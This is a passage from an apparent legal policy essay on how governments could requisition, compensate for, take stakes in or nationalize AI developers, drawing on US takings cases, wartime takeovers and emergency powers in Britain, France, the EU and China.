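A displaced customer has a stronger claim to compensation if it has a property right in the supply itself. In December 1917 the government requisitioned all the electricity that a company at Niagara Falls could generate from its canal. A paper mill had a right to draw 730 cubic feet of water per second from the same canal, and New York law treated that right as real estate. The mill lost its water for almost ten months, which cost it about $305,000 in overhead. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *International Paper Company v. United States* (1931) that the government had taken the mill's own property and had to pay for it.

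The government must also pay if it takes over a customer's rights under a contract. During the First World War, officials took over a half-built ship along with the benefit of the buyer's earlier payments, plans and low contract price. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924) that the government had taken the buyer's contract rights.

Whether a cloud customer is compensated could therefore depend on the wording of its contract. A customer that leases particular servers has something like the paper mill's water right, while one that has bought a promise of capacity has something like Omnia's steel. AI developers are often cloud customers themselves, so if the government requisitioned chips from a cloud company, a developer with only a service contract could lose access to them and have no claim to compensation.

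### Rent, goodwill and running losses

When the government takes property for a limited time, it normally owes rent, but it can be difficult to decide what kind. In 1942 the War Department took over about 93,000 square feet of a Chicago warehouse that General Motors leased for storing car parts. The company had to clear the space and tear out its storage bins. A jury awarded $38,598, roughly the ordinary long-term rent. General Motors offered to prove that moving had cost it more than $46,000 and that it had lost $31,000 worth of fixtures, while it still owed its landlord about $40,000 for the year.

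The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that ordinary rent was too little. The government had to pay what a long-term tenant would charge someone who wanted a full, working warehouse for a short time, a price that would reflect the tenant's cost of moving out. The government also had to pay for the fixtures. The Court excluded lost profits and goodwill, as it would have if the government had bought the building outright.

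Four years later the Court made an exception for goodwill. The Army had taken over a family laundry in Omaha in November 1942 and washed soldiers' clothes there until March 1946, keeping most of the 180 employees. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving the public and, by its own account, lost all its customers. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent and about $46,000 for damage to the machinery.

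In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld those amounts but ruled 5 to 4 that the company could also claim for its "trade routes", meaning its customer lists and its customers' habit of coming back. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that an owner who loses a building for good can take the business elsewhere, but one who expects the plant back at any time can only wait. The company still had to prove that a buyer would have paid for the trade routes. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that the Army had never used the laundry's customers and should not have to pay for them.

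Another problem is what the state owes when a business loses money under its control. In May 1943 the government seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. At the Pewee Coal Company it put up American flags and signs reading "United States Property!", and made the mine's officials act as its agents. The mine lost $36,129 before the government gave it back in October. The Court of Claims awarded the company $2,241, the part of the loss that came mainly from a wage increase the government had ordered.

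In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices agreed that this was a taking, and five upheld the award, though for different reasons. Justice Hugo Black and three others thought that a government that runs a business must bear its losses, just as it may keep the profits. Justice Stanley Reed, whose vote decided the case, would have charged the government only for losses that it had caused. On Reed's narrower view, the owners of an AI developer that was already losing money would go on bearing those losses during a seizure.

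### A fifth of a developer's capacity for 90 days

Suppose a valid statute lets the government take a fifth of a developer's chips for 90 days to run its own software. The developer is the size of Anthropic, which had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If all this revenue comes from serving customers, every chip is busy, and the developer cannot find replacements, it loses about $3.4 billion in sales.

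No public price exists for renting so much capacity, but the developer's own costs are a rough substitute. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026).

| Measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | One fifth of $17 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Rent at the developer's average cost | One fifth of $9.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
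| Rent with an assumed 50 percent premium for a short term | 1.5 times $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion |

A court would probably award rent, and the warehouse case supports adding some premium. The 50 percent figure is a guess, but a judge could look at real contracts. Caijing reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing power on short terms that quarter. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company's contracts with SpaceX have 90-day notice terms. Those contracts may show what capacity costs when neither side commits for long.

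Both starting figures are probably too high. Some of the $9.9 billion presumably pays for training. If 40 percent does, the basic rent for a fifth of the serving chips would fall to about $1.2 billion. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic counts sales through cloud marketplaces at their full price, although the cloud companies keep part of the money.

Rent of $2.0 billion would cover what the developer pays for the chips, but not the other $1.4 billion, which would have gone toward salaries, research and any profit. The laundry case would not help much, because the developer could still serve most of its customers with its remaining chips. If the government took all the chips and the customers left, the developer could claim for their lost patronage even if it was unprofitable, since Frankfurter accepted that a business losing money can still have valuable customer relationships.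 But it would need solid evidence that its customers would otherwise have stayed, which is hard to get when they can switch models quickly.

The government would pay more if it took the chips with the developer's model running on them, because it would be using the model as well as the machines. A fair rent would then be closer to what customers pay for reserved access, perhaps $3.4 billion minus a bulk discount. A rated order for the same service would cost about as much. So the government would pay least by taking the machines without the developer's model and supplying its own.

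### What a copy of the weights is worth

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is the best answer to the argument that copying weights takes nothing from the developer. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their test data to get a product approved, and Congress let the agency use one company's data when reviewing a rival's application. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data and guarded it closely.

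Justice Harry Blackmun held that a trade secret is property under the takings clause if state law treats it as property. A secret is valuable because its owner can keep others from using it. Once others can use it, he wrote, the owner has lost its property, and it is "irrelevant" that the information is still useful to the owner. This reasoning applies well to model weights.

But Monsanto won only in part. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, and the Court held that breaking this guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee, and so no claim, for data it submitted before or after those years. A developer that voluntarily gives the government its weights for testing should therefore get a guarantee of secrecy first. If officials copy the weights by force, the developer has not traded them for anything, so it probably would not need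 a guarantee, but no court has ruled on that.

There is little other case law. Musser found only one decision that struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The statute was a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, and the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. More recently, Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. xAI failed to get an injunction in March 2026 because it had not shown that the law threatened any real secret, and it has appealed. A developer forced to hand over a copy of its weights would have a much stronger case.

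A copy of a model's weights would be hard to price. Compensation for a trade secret depends on how much market value it has lost. If the military kept its copy secret, rivals would learn nothing, and the developer might lose little more than the license fee the military would otherwise have paid. If the copy leaked, the loss could approach the full value of the model. Leading developers rarely sell their weights, so a court would have few sales to compare. Justice Frankfurter allowed judges in that situation to consider what the property is worth to its owner, as evidence of what a similar owner would pay.

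Compensation would also depend on timing. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* notes that leading models lose their value within months, when a newer one appears. The government could argue that it had copied a model that would soon be worth little. The developer would answer that a leaked copy also helps its rivals build their next models.

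### The price of a usage policy

Suppose instead that the government compels a developer to supply its model under an "any lawful use" clause, at the usual price. The developer keeps its chips, weights and revenue but loses the right to refuse certain uses. It could argue that this is a taking, because property includes control over use. But the developer is selling a service, and in the warehouse case the Court expressly left open whether the government can condemn a service, giving heat and light as examples.

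Even if a court found a taking, it would probably award very little. Frankfurter limited compensation to value that one owner could transfer to another, and he treated losses from an owner's "idiosyncratic attachment" to property as a burden of citizenship. A developer's sincere objection to autonomous weapons has no market price. If customers left in protest, the developer would lose goodwill, which courts normally exclude from compensation.

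The developer could more plausibly claim costs that any willing seller would add to the price, such as extra testing or insurance against lawsuits. Its best evidence would be that it had charged another customer more for a license without the limits. But that sale would weaken its case against the order itself.

### Late payment and unlawful seizure

Compensation often comes years after the taking. The Army took the Omaha laundry in 1942, and in 1949 the Supreme Court sent the case back to have the compensation recalculated. Pewee waited almost eight years for a final ruling on its $2,241. The government may owe interest for the delay, but by the time an AI developer won its case, its model might be several generations out of date. Compensation also cannot make a leaked file secret again or undo a use of the model that the developer had tried to prevent.

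Offering to pay does not make an unauthorized seizure lawful, as Truman's defeat in the steel case showed. The U.S. Supreme Court cited that case in a footnote to its gold mine decision, which said that the ordinary remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction. But if Congress has authorized the taking, a court will usually not stop it just because the owner has not yet been paid. The Supreme Court overturned Monsanto's injunction because the company could sue for compensation afterwards under the Tucker Act, which allows such claims against the federal government.

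A developer therefore has to decide early whether to keep officials away from its weights or seek compensation for them. To keep officials away, it should argue that they have no authority to take the weights. A claim for compensation generally assumes that they did have authority, and the government may deny this when asked to pay. In the Niagara case, years after it had used the power, the government argued that Congress had never authorized the requisition. Holmes gave this argument "scant consideration" because officials had raised no such doubt until it was time to pay.

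## Nationalization, part-ownership and control without ownership

A government that pays rent for a block of chips, or a fee for one copy of a model, gets something that soon goes out of date. It would need lasting control of a developer to get all of its future models.

Nationalization gives the state control of a company, usually by making it the owner. Governments often settle for less. They can run a business for a time and hand it back. They can hold a minority of the shares, or a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions regardless of its size. They can also steer the firm without owning any of it, through contracts and security rules, such as limits on who may work on a project or use the product.

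A takeover counts as nationalization here if the state can choose who runs the firm and can keep that power until it decides to give it up. The 2009 takeover of General Motors met both conditions, because the Treasury held about 61 percent of the new company after the bankruptcy and no law set a date for it to sell. Officials promised to stay out of daily business, but this did not remove the Treasury's power to choose who ran the company. The Treasury sold its last shares in 2013.

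### Railways and telephones in the First World War

In August 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, Congress included a clause in an Army funding law that let the president take possession of any transportation system in wartime. By December 1917 loaded freight cars were clogging the eastern ports, partly because officials had marked so many shipments urgent that the label meant little. President Woodrow Wilson took over most of the country's railways at the end of that month and put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge.

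McAdoo ran the competing lines as one system. In his first order, he told them to ignore the routes shippers had chosen whenever another route was faster. In May 1918 he relieved the railway presidents of their duties and appointed federal managers, many of them from the same companies. The owners kept their shares and received rent, which Congress based on the railways' average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The law that set the rent also required the government to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty.

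McAdoo later asked for five more years of federal control, and the railway unions backed a plan for the government to buy the lines. Congress agreed to neither. The companies got their railways back on March 1, 1920, with their income guaranteed for another six months. Federal control had cost the Treasury more than $1 billion.

Congress passed a separate resolution for the telephone network in July 1918. Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who had long wanted the Post Office to own the network, took it over at the end of the month. He changed less than McAdoo did. He left AT&T's managers in place and agreed to payments that let the company keep paying its usual dividend. He also introduced a charge for connecting a new telephone and raised long-distance rates. States challenged his power to set rates, and the Supreme Court sided with him in June 1919, seven months after the fighting ended.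 Burleson returned the network at the end of July 1919, after a loss in the low tens of millions of dollars.

Neither takeover was nationalization. McAdoo could replace the managers, but Congress had already limited how long he could keep control. Burleson had the same kind of temporary power and used less of it. But even a temporary takeover could have lasting effects on an AI developer. The government held the railways for 26 months, and an AI company returned to its owners after that long would be selling models trained entirely under government direction.

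### The Manhattan Project

In the Manhattan Project, the Army hired companies and a university to help produce the first atomic bombs. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. The government owned the plants and paid the bills, which came to about $2 billion by the end of the war. People who want the government to build advanced AI often cite the project, but it is a poor precedent for nationalizing a company because the Army did not take one over.

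The contractors did bargain. DuPont had been called a profiteer after the First World War and wanted to avoid the charge again, so it accepted its costs plus a fee of one dollar and gave up any patents. In return it got protection from liability and the right to leave after the war. It did not bargain for a say in how the military used the bomb. Some of the project's scientists did want a say. The Franck Report, written by a group of them in Chicago in June 1945, urged a public demonstration before any attack on Japan, but the government did not have to follow it. An AI developer that wanted its usage policy to apply in such a project would need to get the limits into the contract before handing over its work.

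The government also had no atomic industry to buy in 1942, so it created one, whereas large AI developers already exist. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, perhaps $35 billion in today's money. Anthropic alone would spend that much on computing in less than a year at its rate for the third quarter of 2026.

Congress came closer to nationalization after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian commission ownership of fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. It also ended private patents on atomic weapons. Congress relaxed the monopoly in 1954 by letting companies own licensed reactors. A similar law for AI would be much harder to pass, because it would close a large industry with shareholders and more than a billion users.

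### Federal shareholdings since 2025

The US government has recently become a shareholder in many companies without nationalizing any of them. The Council on Foreign Relations counts thirty deals worth $26.7 billion since January 2025, more than half of them through the Commerce Department. The government's rights vary widely from deal to deal.

The largest of these stakes is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government took 9.9 percent of the company by converting unpaid subsidies into stock. The money came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chipmaking, and from a related defense program, so the DPA was not involved. Infrastructure Brief notes that the administration describes the stake as passive. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Fortune (2026) put the stake's value at $42 billion in July, so the government has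 a large interest in Intel's success, but the stake gives it little power to direct the company. Trump had put pressure on Intel without any shares two weeks before the deal, when he publicly demanded the chief executive's resignation.

The Pentagon relied on the DPA for its stake in MP Materials, which mines rare earth elements. In July 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock, making it the company's largest shareholder. The Congressional Research Service found from the company's filings that the Pentagon used section 303, in Title III. That section does not mention buying shares. According to Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America's new industrial equity deals* (2026), the government combined several legal powers in the deal, including powers to lend the company money and support the price of its product. The loans and price support probably give the Pentagon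 more influence over MP Materials than its shares do.

The Washington Examiner's *Unusual government interventions into the private sector under Trump* reports that a deal with the magnet maker Vulcan Elements used a $620 million loan from a Pentagon lending office and $50 million in CHIPS Act incentives.

The government paid nothing for its golden share in U.S. Steel. The share was a condition of approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel in June 2025, and it lets the government veto plant shutdowns and certain other decisions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the commerce secretary reportedly threatened to use the veto. This is the hardest of the recent cases to classify, because the government's power has no end date and has changed a company decision. But the government cannot appoint the company's management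 or tell it what to make, so U.S. Steel remains a private firm subject to a government veto.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act, the House bill that would also narrow Title I, would set several limits on buying shares under the DPA. The government could not make a purchase that left it with "15 percent or more" of a company. Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy puts the MP Materials stake at 15 percent, so the bill would bar a deal of that size.

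Before the government could buy shares in a company under the DPA, the manager of the DPA's fund would have to report to Congress that the company could not raise equity from private investors on reasonable terms. Leading AI developers have raised large sums privately, so this condition alone would probably rule out a DPA stake in one of them, at least until investors lost interest. The government would also have to sell its shares as soon as commercially feasible, which makes the Act poorly suited to lasting control. Congress would receive the deal documents within ten days and a valuation every year.

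But the bill would loosen the law on spending. Section 303 spending of more than $50 million on a single shortfall currently needs an act of Congress, although presidents regularly waive this requirement in an emergency or to avert a severe shortfall. H.R. 7688 would remove both the requirement and the waiver, and instead require notice to Congress for spending above $100 million. The bill's limits on shares would apply only to the DPA, so the government could still convert other subsidies into stock, as it did with Intel, or demand a golden share when it reviews a merger.

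### From a national project to public shares

Early proposals to nationalize AI were about security. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start its own project to build superintelligence. He thought a startup could not protect its model weights from Chinese spies, and that such an important weapon belonged under a military chain of command. He expected the companies to join more or less voluntarily, without soldiers seizing their laboratories, and to end up working with the government much as Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon.

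In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI with human-level abilities. Under its plan, AI and cloud companies would have stayed private but received long-term contracts paid for with public money, and the supplies they needed would have received DX ratings, the DPA's highest priority.

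Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis had already described a slower route in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). They expected the government to avoid a full takeover because of the legal obstacles and the damage to American innovation. Instead it would gain control gradually as the risks grew, through measures such as security requirements, oversight and contracts. The events of 2026 look more like their forecast than like Aschenbrenner's. For example, the Commerce Department's June export order let the government decide for a few days who could use Anthropic's models, without owning any of the company. SiliconANGLE reports that the department lifted the restrictions on July 1.

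"Soft nationalization" is a misleading name for export rules, which can stop a company from serving certain people but do not let officials appoint its managers or direct its research.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in 2024 that merging the Western AI projects into one would put too much power in too few hands, and that the security benefits were uncertain. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, accept that a national project would make safeguards easier to impose and keep dangerous models from spreading, but they still rate the risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control over AI as high under such a project. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Their objection therefore applies to any company or state racing to build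 superintelligence.

By 2026 the debate had moved toward who should profit from AI. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their stock into a public fund. Companies with other businesses would have to split them off, so that the public held shares only in the AI business. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge and so owe the public a share.

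Sanders also wants public control of the companies. A seven-member commission would vote the shares, and his op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* calls for equal representation on each company's board. The president would nominate the commissioners from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, no more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and one would need expertise in AI safety.

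The promised payments look less certain than the voting power. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value a year, about $350 billion at the estimated $7 trillion, or a little over $1,000 a person. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its stock and that Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. The companies would surely challenge the tax in court, perhaps as a taking without compensation. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

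OpenAI has offered a much smaller share. Fortune (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately suggested a government stake well before Sanders announced his bill. In July, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) carried a report that the company had discussed giving the government 5 percent. Other developers were meant to do the same, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would. Trump had said in June that the public could become "a partner" in AI companies.

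Even a small stake could affect how the government regulates. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. In *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), Axios points out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest when it decided whether to limit the release of one of the company's models. This seems a serious objection to voluntary stakes, because a government that wants to restrain a developer should be reluctant to profit from its growth.

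*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) goes further than Sanders, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and arguing that it cannot be left to oligarchs. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Adam Thierer, R Street Institute, 2026) replies to the earlier proposals, observing that people demand political control, or even public ownership, in every major technological revolution. That is a fair warning, but Congress has sometimes agreed with such demands, as it did in the Atomic Energy Act. Critics in Columbia Gorge News predict that Sanders's tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. His bill has rules to stop companies from moving their headquarters to avoid the tax, but it cannot stop researchers from taking jobs overseas.

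### Who could rewrite the usage policy

The table applies each arrangement to an AI developer.

| Arrangement | Nationalization? | Power over the usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership, as at General Motors | Yes | The state can rewrite it |
| Temporary operation, as with the railways | No | The state can probably suspend it until the company goes back to its owners |
| State project with contractors, as in the Manhattan Project | No | The parties settle it in the contract |
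| Passive minority stake, as in Intel | No | Almost none |
| Stake combined with loans and purchases, as in MP Materials | No | The state must bargain, from a strong position |
| Golden share, as in U.S. Steel | No | The state can veto changes, if the share covers the policy |
| Half the votes and board seats, as Sanders proposes | Borderline | The state can block changes but needs some private support to make them |

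A majority owner could have quickly removed Anthropic's two prohibitions by appointing directors who agreed to do so. A temporary operator would have nearly the same power if the law let it exercise the company's contract rights. Within days of taking charge of the railways, McAdoo did something similar when his order on freight routes overrode the terms on which customers used them.

A golden share is of limited use to a government in the Pentagon's position because a veto can only block changes. If a developer's policy banned autonomous weapons, the government could not use its veto to remove the ban. It could stop a developer that had accepted "any lawful use" from adding a ban later. It could also agree not to veto something else, such as a merger, in exchange for the change it wanted.

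Sanders's commission would hold half the votes, so the bill is a borderline case. He expects the commissioners to restrain AI companies, and their legal duties would include promoting public safety. But a president who wanted looser military terms could nominate people who shared that view. The president's influence would depend largely on whether he or she could also fire commissioners who disagreed, a power Trump has claimed over independent agencies.

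Although nationalization could make it easier for the government to lift limits on its own soldiers' use of a model, it could also make limits on ordinary customers harder to keep. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the passenger railway Amtrak is part of the government under the First Amendment, because Congress had created it by special law to serve public goals and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A nationalized developer set up in the same way would have to respect its customers' free speech rights. A private developer can forbid customers to use its model for political campaigning, but a nationalized one might have to defend that rule in court.

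### What Congress would have to pass

No current US statute lets the president nationalize an AI developer. Neither the DPA nor the plant-seizure laws let him take a company's shares. The 1916 railway clause is still in the military code, but it covers only transportation. The Government Corporation Control Act also bars an agency from setting up or acquiring a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically authorizes it.

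Congress would therefore need to pass a new law, and it would first have to decide what to take. If the government took the shares, it would get the whole company, including its debts, lawsuits and foreign subsidiaries. If it took only the weights, code and data centers, it would avoid many of those obligations but might lose the contracts for rented chips that the developer needs to operate. In either case Congress would have to decide how to value the company and provide the money, which for the largest developers could exceed a trillion dollars.

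The law would also have to establish who runs the company. If a new agency ran it, federal hiring rules and pay limits would make it hard to keep researchers, whom rivals can pay far more. Congress could exempt a government-owned corporation from those rules, but would then need another way to supervise it. To preserve any company limits on military use or surveillance, lawmakers would have to write them into the statute, because the new owner could change company policy.

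Rivals are a harder problem, because if Congress nationalized only Anthropic, customers and staff could move to OpenAI or Google. The 1946 law dealt with this by banning private ownership across the whole field. For AI, Congress would have to buy every leading developer or forbid those it did not buy from training large models, and it still would not control developers in China.

### The White House accord of September 2026

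The administration has so far chosen a much lighter approach. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Reuters reported that the White House set the first deadlines on December 3. The companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

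*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government gained no shares or vetoes, and a company that broke its promises would violate no law specific to the accord. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deceiving customers, but that would be an indirect way to enforce AI safety.

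Agencies could strengthen the accord without new legislation by making its standards a condition of their contracts. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Even then, it would mainly govern how companies test and secure their models. The accord does not give the government a right to use a model for purposes the developer forbids. Anthropic signed it four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, and the Pentagon's ban on Claude stayed in place.

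## Comparable powers in other countries

Several governments have broader powers over companies than the DPA gives an American president, at least on paper. French law, for example, lets the prime minister requisition any service from any company in an emergency, while American lawyers still argue about whether the DPA covers a change to an AI model.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What the state can demand | Payment |
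|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An emergency that threatens serious damage in the UK | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if time is short | Property, and almost anything else an act of Parliament could require | Optional under the act, but human rights law usually requires it |
| UK: royal prerogative | War or a similar need | Ministers | British ships, and in war other property that no statute covers | For ships in 1982, a sum the parties agreed or an arbitrator set |
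| France: defense code | A threat to the nation, or an urgent defense need | Council of Ministers, or the prime minister alone in urgent cases | Any person, property or service | Direct costs, or the normal commercial price |
| EU: Chips Act | A serious chip shortage | Council of member states, then the Commission | Chips, from makers that accepted the duty | A fair and reasonable price |
| EU: internal market emergency regulation | A crisis that disrupts the single market | Council, then the Commission | Goods, if the firm agrees | The agreed price |
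| China: mobilization law | A threat to sovereignty, unity, territory, security or development interests | Standing committee of the legislature | Facilities, equipment and premises, plus priority supply of data and software | "Fair and reasonable" compensation for direct losses |
| China: National Intelligence Law | None | Intelligence agencies | Assistance, and the use of vehicles, communications equipment and buildings | A fee or compensation for property |

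### Britain

Parliament passed the *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939* ten days before Britain declared war on Germany. It let the government make any regulations that seemed "necessary or expedient" for defense, public safety or essential supplies. Under those regulations, officials could take over any property or business. In May 1940 Parliament also let the government require people to place "themselves, their services, and their property" at its disposal. That wording would easily have covered an order to retrain an AI model.

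A companion act set the compensation. For land, the government paid the rent a tenant would have offered just before the taking, excluding any increase caused by the emergency. Under a similar rule, the owner of AI chips would not receive the high short-term prices that an American court might take into account.

In 1943 the British government used its wartime regulations to buy out the shareholders of Short Brothers, an aircraft maker whose management it distrusted. The shareholders wanted a proportionate part of the whole company's value. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, gave them only the market price of their individual shares, which was lower. Investors in an AI developer could lose a great deal under that rule, because a buyer normally pays extra for control.

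Ministers also hold some powers without any statute, under the royal prerogative. In 1916 the army took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London for its flying corps, and the government claimed that the prerogative let it do so without paying. The House of Lords rejected that claim in 1920, ruling that Parliament had already passed laws on taking property for defense and that the government had to follow them, including their rules on payment.

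The prerogative came up again after British forces destroyed oil installations in Burma in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. The House of Lords ruled 3 to 2 for Burmah Oil, holding that the government must pay for property it destroys under the prerogative, except for damage done in battle. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which retroactively cancelled the company's right to compensation. Congress could not cancel an American owner's claim to compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

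The best modern example of the prerogative comes from the Falklands War. On April 4, 1982, two days after Argentina invaded the islands, the government authorized ministers to requisition any British ship and anything on board, wherever the ship was. It requisitioned the liners *Canberra* and *Queen Elizabeth 2*, among others, but chartered many ships by agreement. The power over ships is centuries old, and a judge said in 1964 that it was "350 years and a civil war too late" to broaden the prerogative, so a minister could not simply extend the power over ships to model weights. In a major war, the minister could rely on the wider prerogative over property that the judges recognized in the Burmah Oil case, but only where no statute already covered the subject.

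The United Kingdom probably has a comparable power. Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* allows emergency regulations that do anything an act of Parliament could do. *Part 2 Emergency powers* expressly includes taking property "with or without compensation". The regulations can also require a person or company to perform a function, which could cover running or retraining a model.

The limits are strict, however. The minister must declare that the regulations are proportionate and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which usually requires reasonable payment for property. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. They cannot prohibit strikes, so a developer's engineers could lawfully refuse to work. The emergency must threaten serious damage in the United Kingdom itself, so a distant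 war would not be enough. Ready Scotland, the Scottish government's emergency guidance, calls the powers a "last resort safety net". No government has used them, even during the Covid pandemic. In its *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review*, the Cabinet Office asked for views ahead of a review of the act in 2027.

A British government with a majority can also get a new law passed quickly. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, Parliament passed an act that let ministers direct Chinese-owned British Steel to keep its blast furnaces running, and take control of the plant if the company refused. A British AI developer should probably worry more about a law of this kind than about the prerogative.

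### France

France rewrote its requisition law in August 2023. Dupont (2024), in *L'indispensable réforme des réquisitions du Code de la défense*, explains that the old rules were designed to supply an army on French soil. They gave troops a right to heat and light in people's homes.

The new code provides two main ways to order requisitions. The Council of Ministers, in which the president takes part, can order them when there is a current or foreseeable threat to essential activities, the population, the territory or the institutions of the republic, or when France must honor a defense commitment to its allies. In urgent cases, the prime minister alone can order them to protect defense interests, even without a threat to the nation as a whole. During the debates, members of parliament gave the example of recovering a military aircraft damaged at sea.

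Both routes cover services, and a requisitioned company must make all its staff and property available and perform whatever services the state requires. The government therefore would not need to show that a model without usage limits is the same product. It could also demand retraining if the order was strictly proportionate and no other adequate means was available in time. Refusal carries up to five years in prison and a fine of €500,000. Dupont adds that officials must normally try to reach an agreement first, so a developer would have a chance to bargain.

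The state pays the normal commercial price if the company already sells a similar service. Otherwise it covers direct material costs and damage, but not lost profit. Retraining a model to remove its refusals has no commercial price, so the developer would probably recover its computing and staff costs but receive nothing for damage to its reputation.

France also has a priority power, which resembles the American system of rated orders but applies only to contracts a company has already signed. *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* extended it from specialized defense contracts to ordinary public contracts for works, supplies and services. An AI subscription that the armed forces bought under such a contract could now get priority over the developer's commercial customers.

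The same law could make it harder for engineers to leave. French employers in vital sectors must identify the jobs they cannot do without, and in a major crisis the government can require the people in those jobs to stay or return. The August law lets the government extend this duty to other operators whose disruption could seriously harm the economy, society or national defense. The government would presumably have to designate an AI developer before the duty applied to it. The DPA has no similar provision for keeping workers in their jobs.

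France has rarely used these powers. Dupont lists five decrees between 1961 and 2022 that authorized requisitions for the nation's general needs. They concerned an attempted military coup, evacuations by air and sea, and helicopters to fight forest fires. During the 1991 Gulf crisis, the government requisitioned very few Air France flights because it chartered most of what it needed. None of the five decrees concerned a software company, so nobody knows how French judges would apply the proportionality test to an AI model.

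### The European Union

The EU's own powers are much weaker, mainly because the treaties leave national security to each member state.

Under the EU's Chips Act of 2023, the Council of member states can declare a crisis when a chip shortage threatens critical sectors. The Commission can then issue priority-rated orders, which require certain chipmakers to serve critical customers first. This duty applies to companies that accepted it in return for a special legal status or public money. The orders cover chips and the materials for making them, but not computing services.

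The EU's internal market emergency regulation of 2024, which took effect in May 2026, grew out of the border closures and export bans of the Covid pandemic. The Commission proposed compulsory priority orders for crisis goods, but the member states and the European Parliament replaced them with requests that a company can decline but must fulfill once it accepts. The regulation excludes semiconductors and defense products. In December 2025 the EU adopted the European Defence Industry Programme, which has its own crisis rules for defense supplies. Those rules need a Council decision before they apply, and are aimed at physical products such as ammunition. A European government that wanted control of an AI model would have to rely on national law.

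### China

The *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010) took effect in July 2010. China's legislature adopted a revised version on August 28, 2026, and it came into force on October 1. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) describes the revision's aim as matching the mobilization system to modern security needs.

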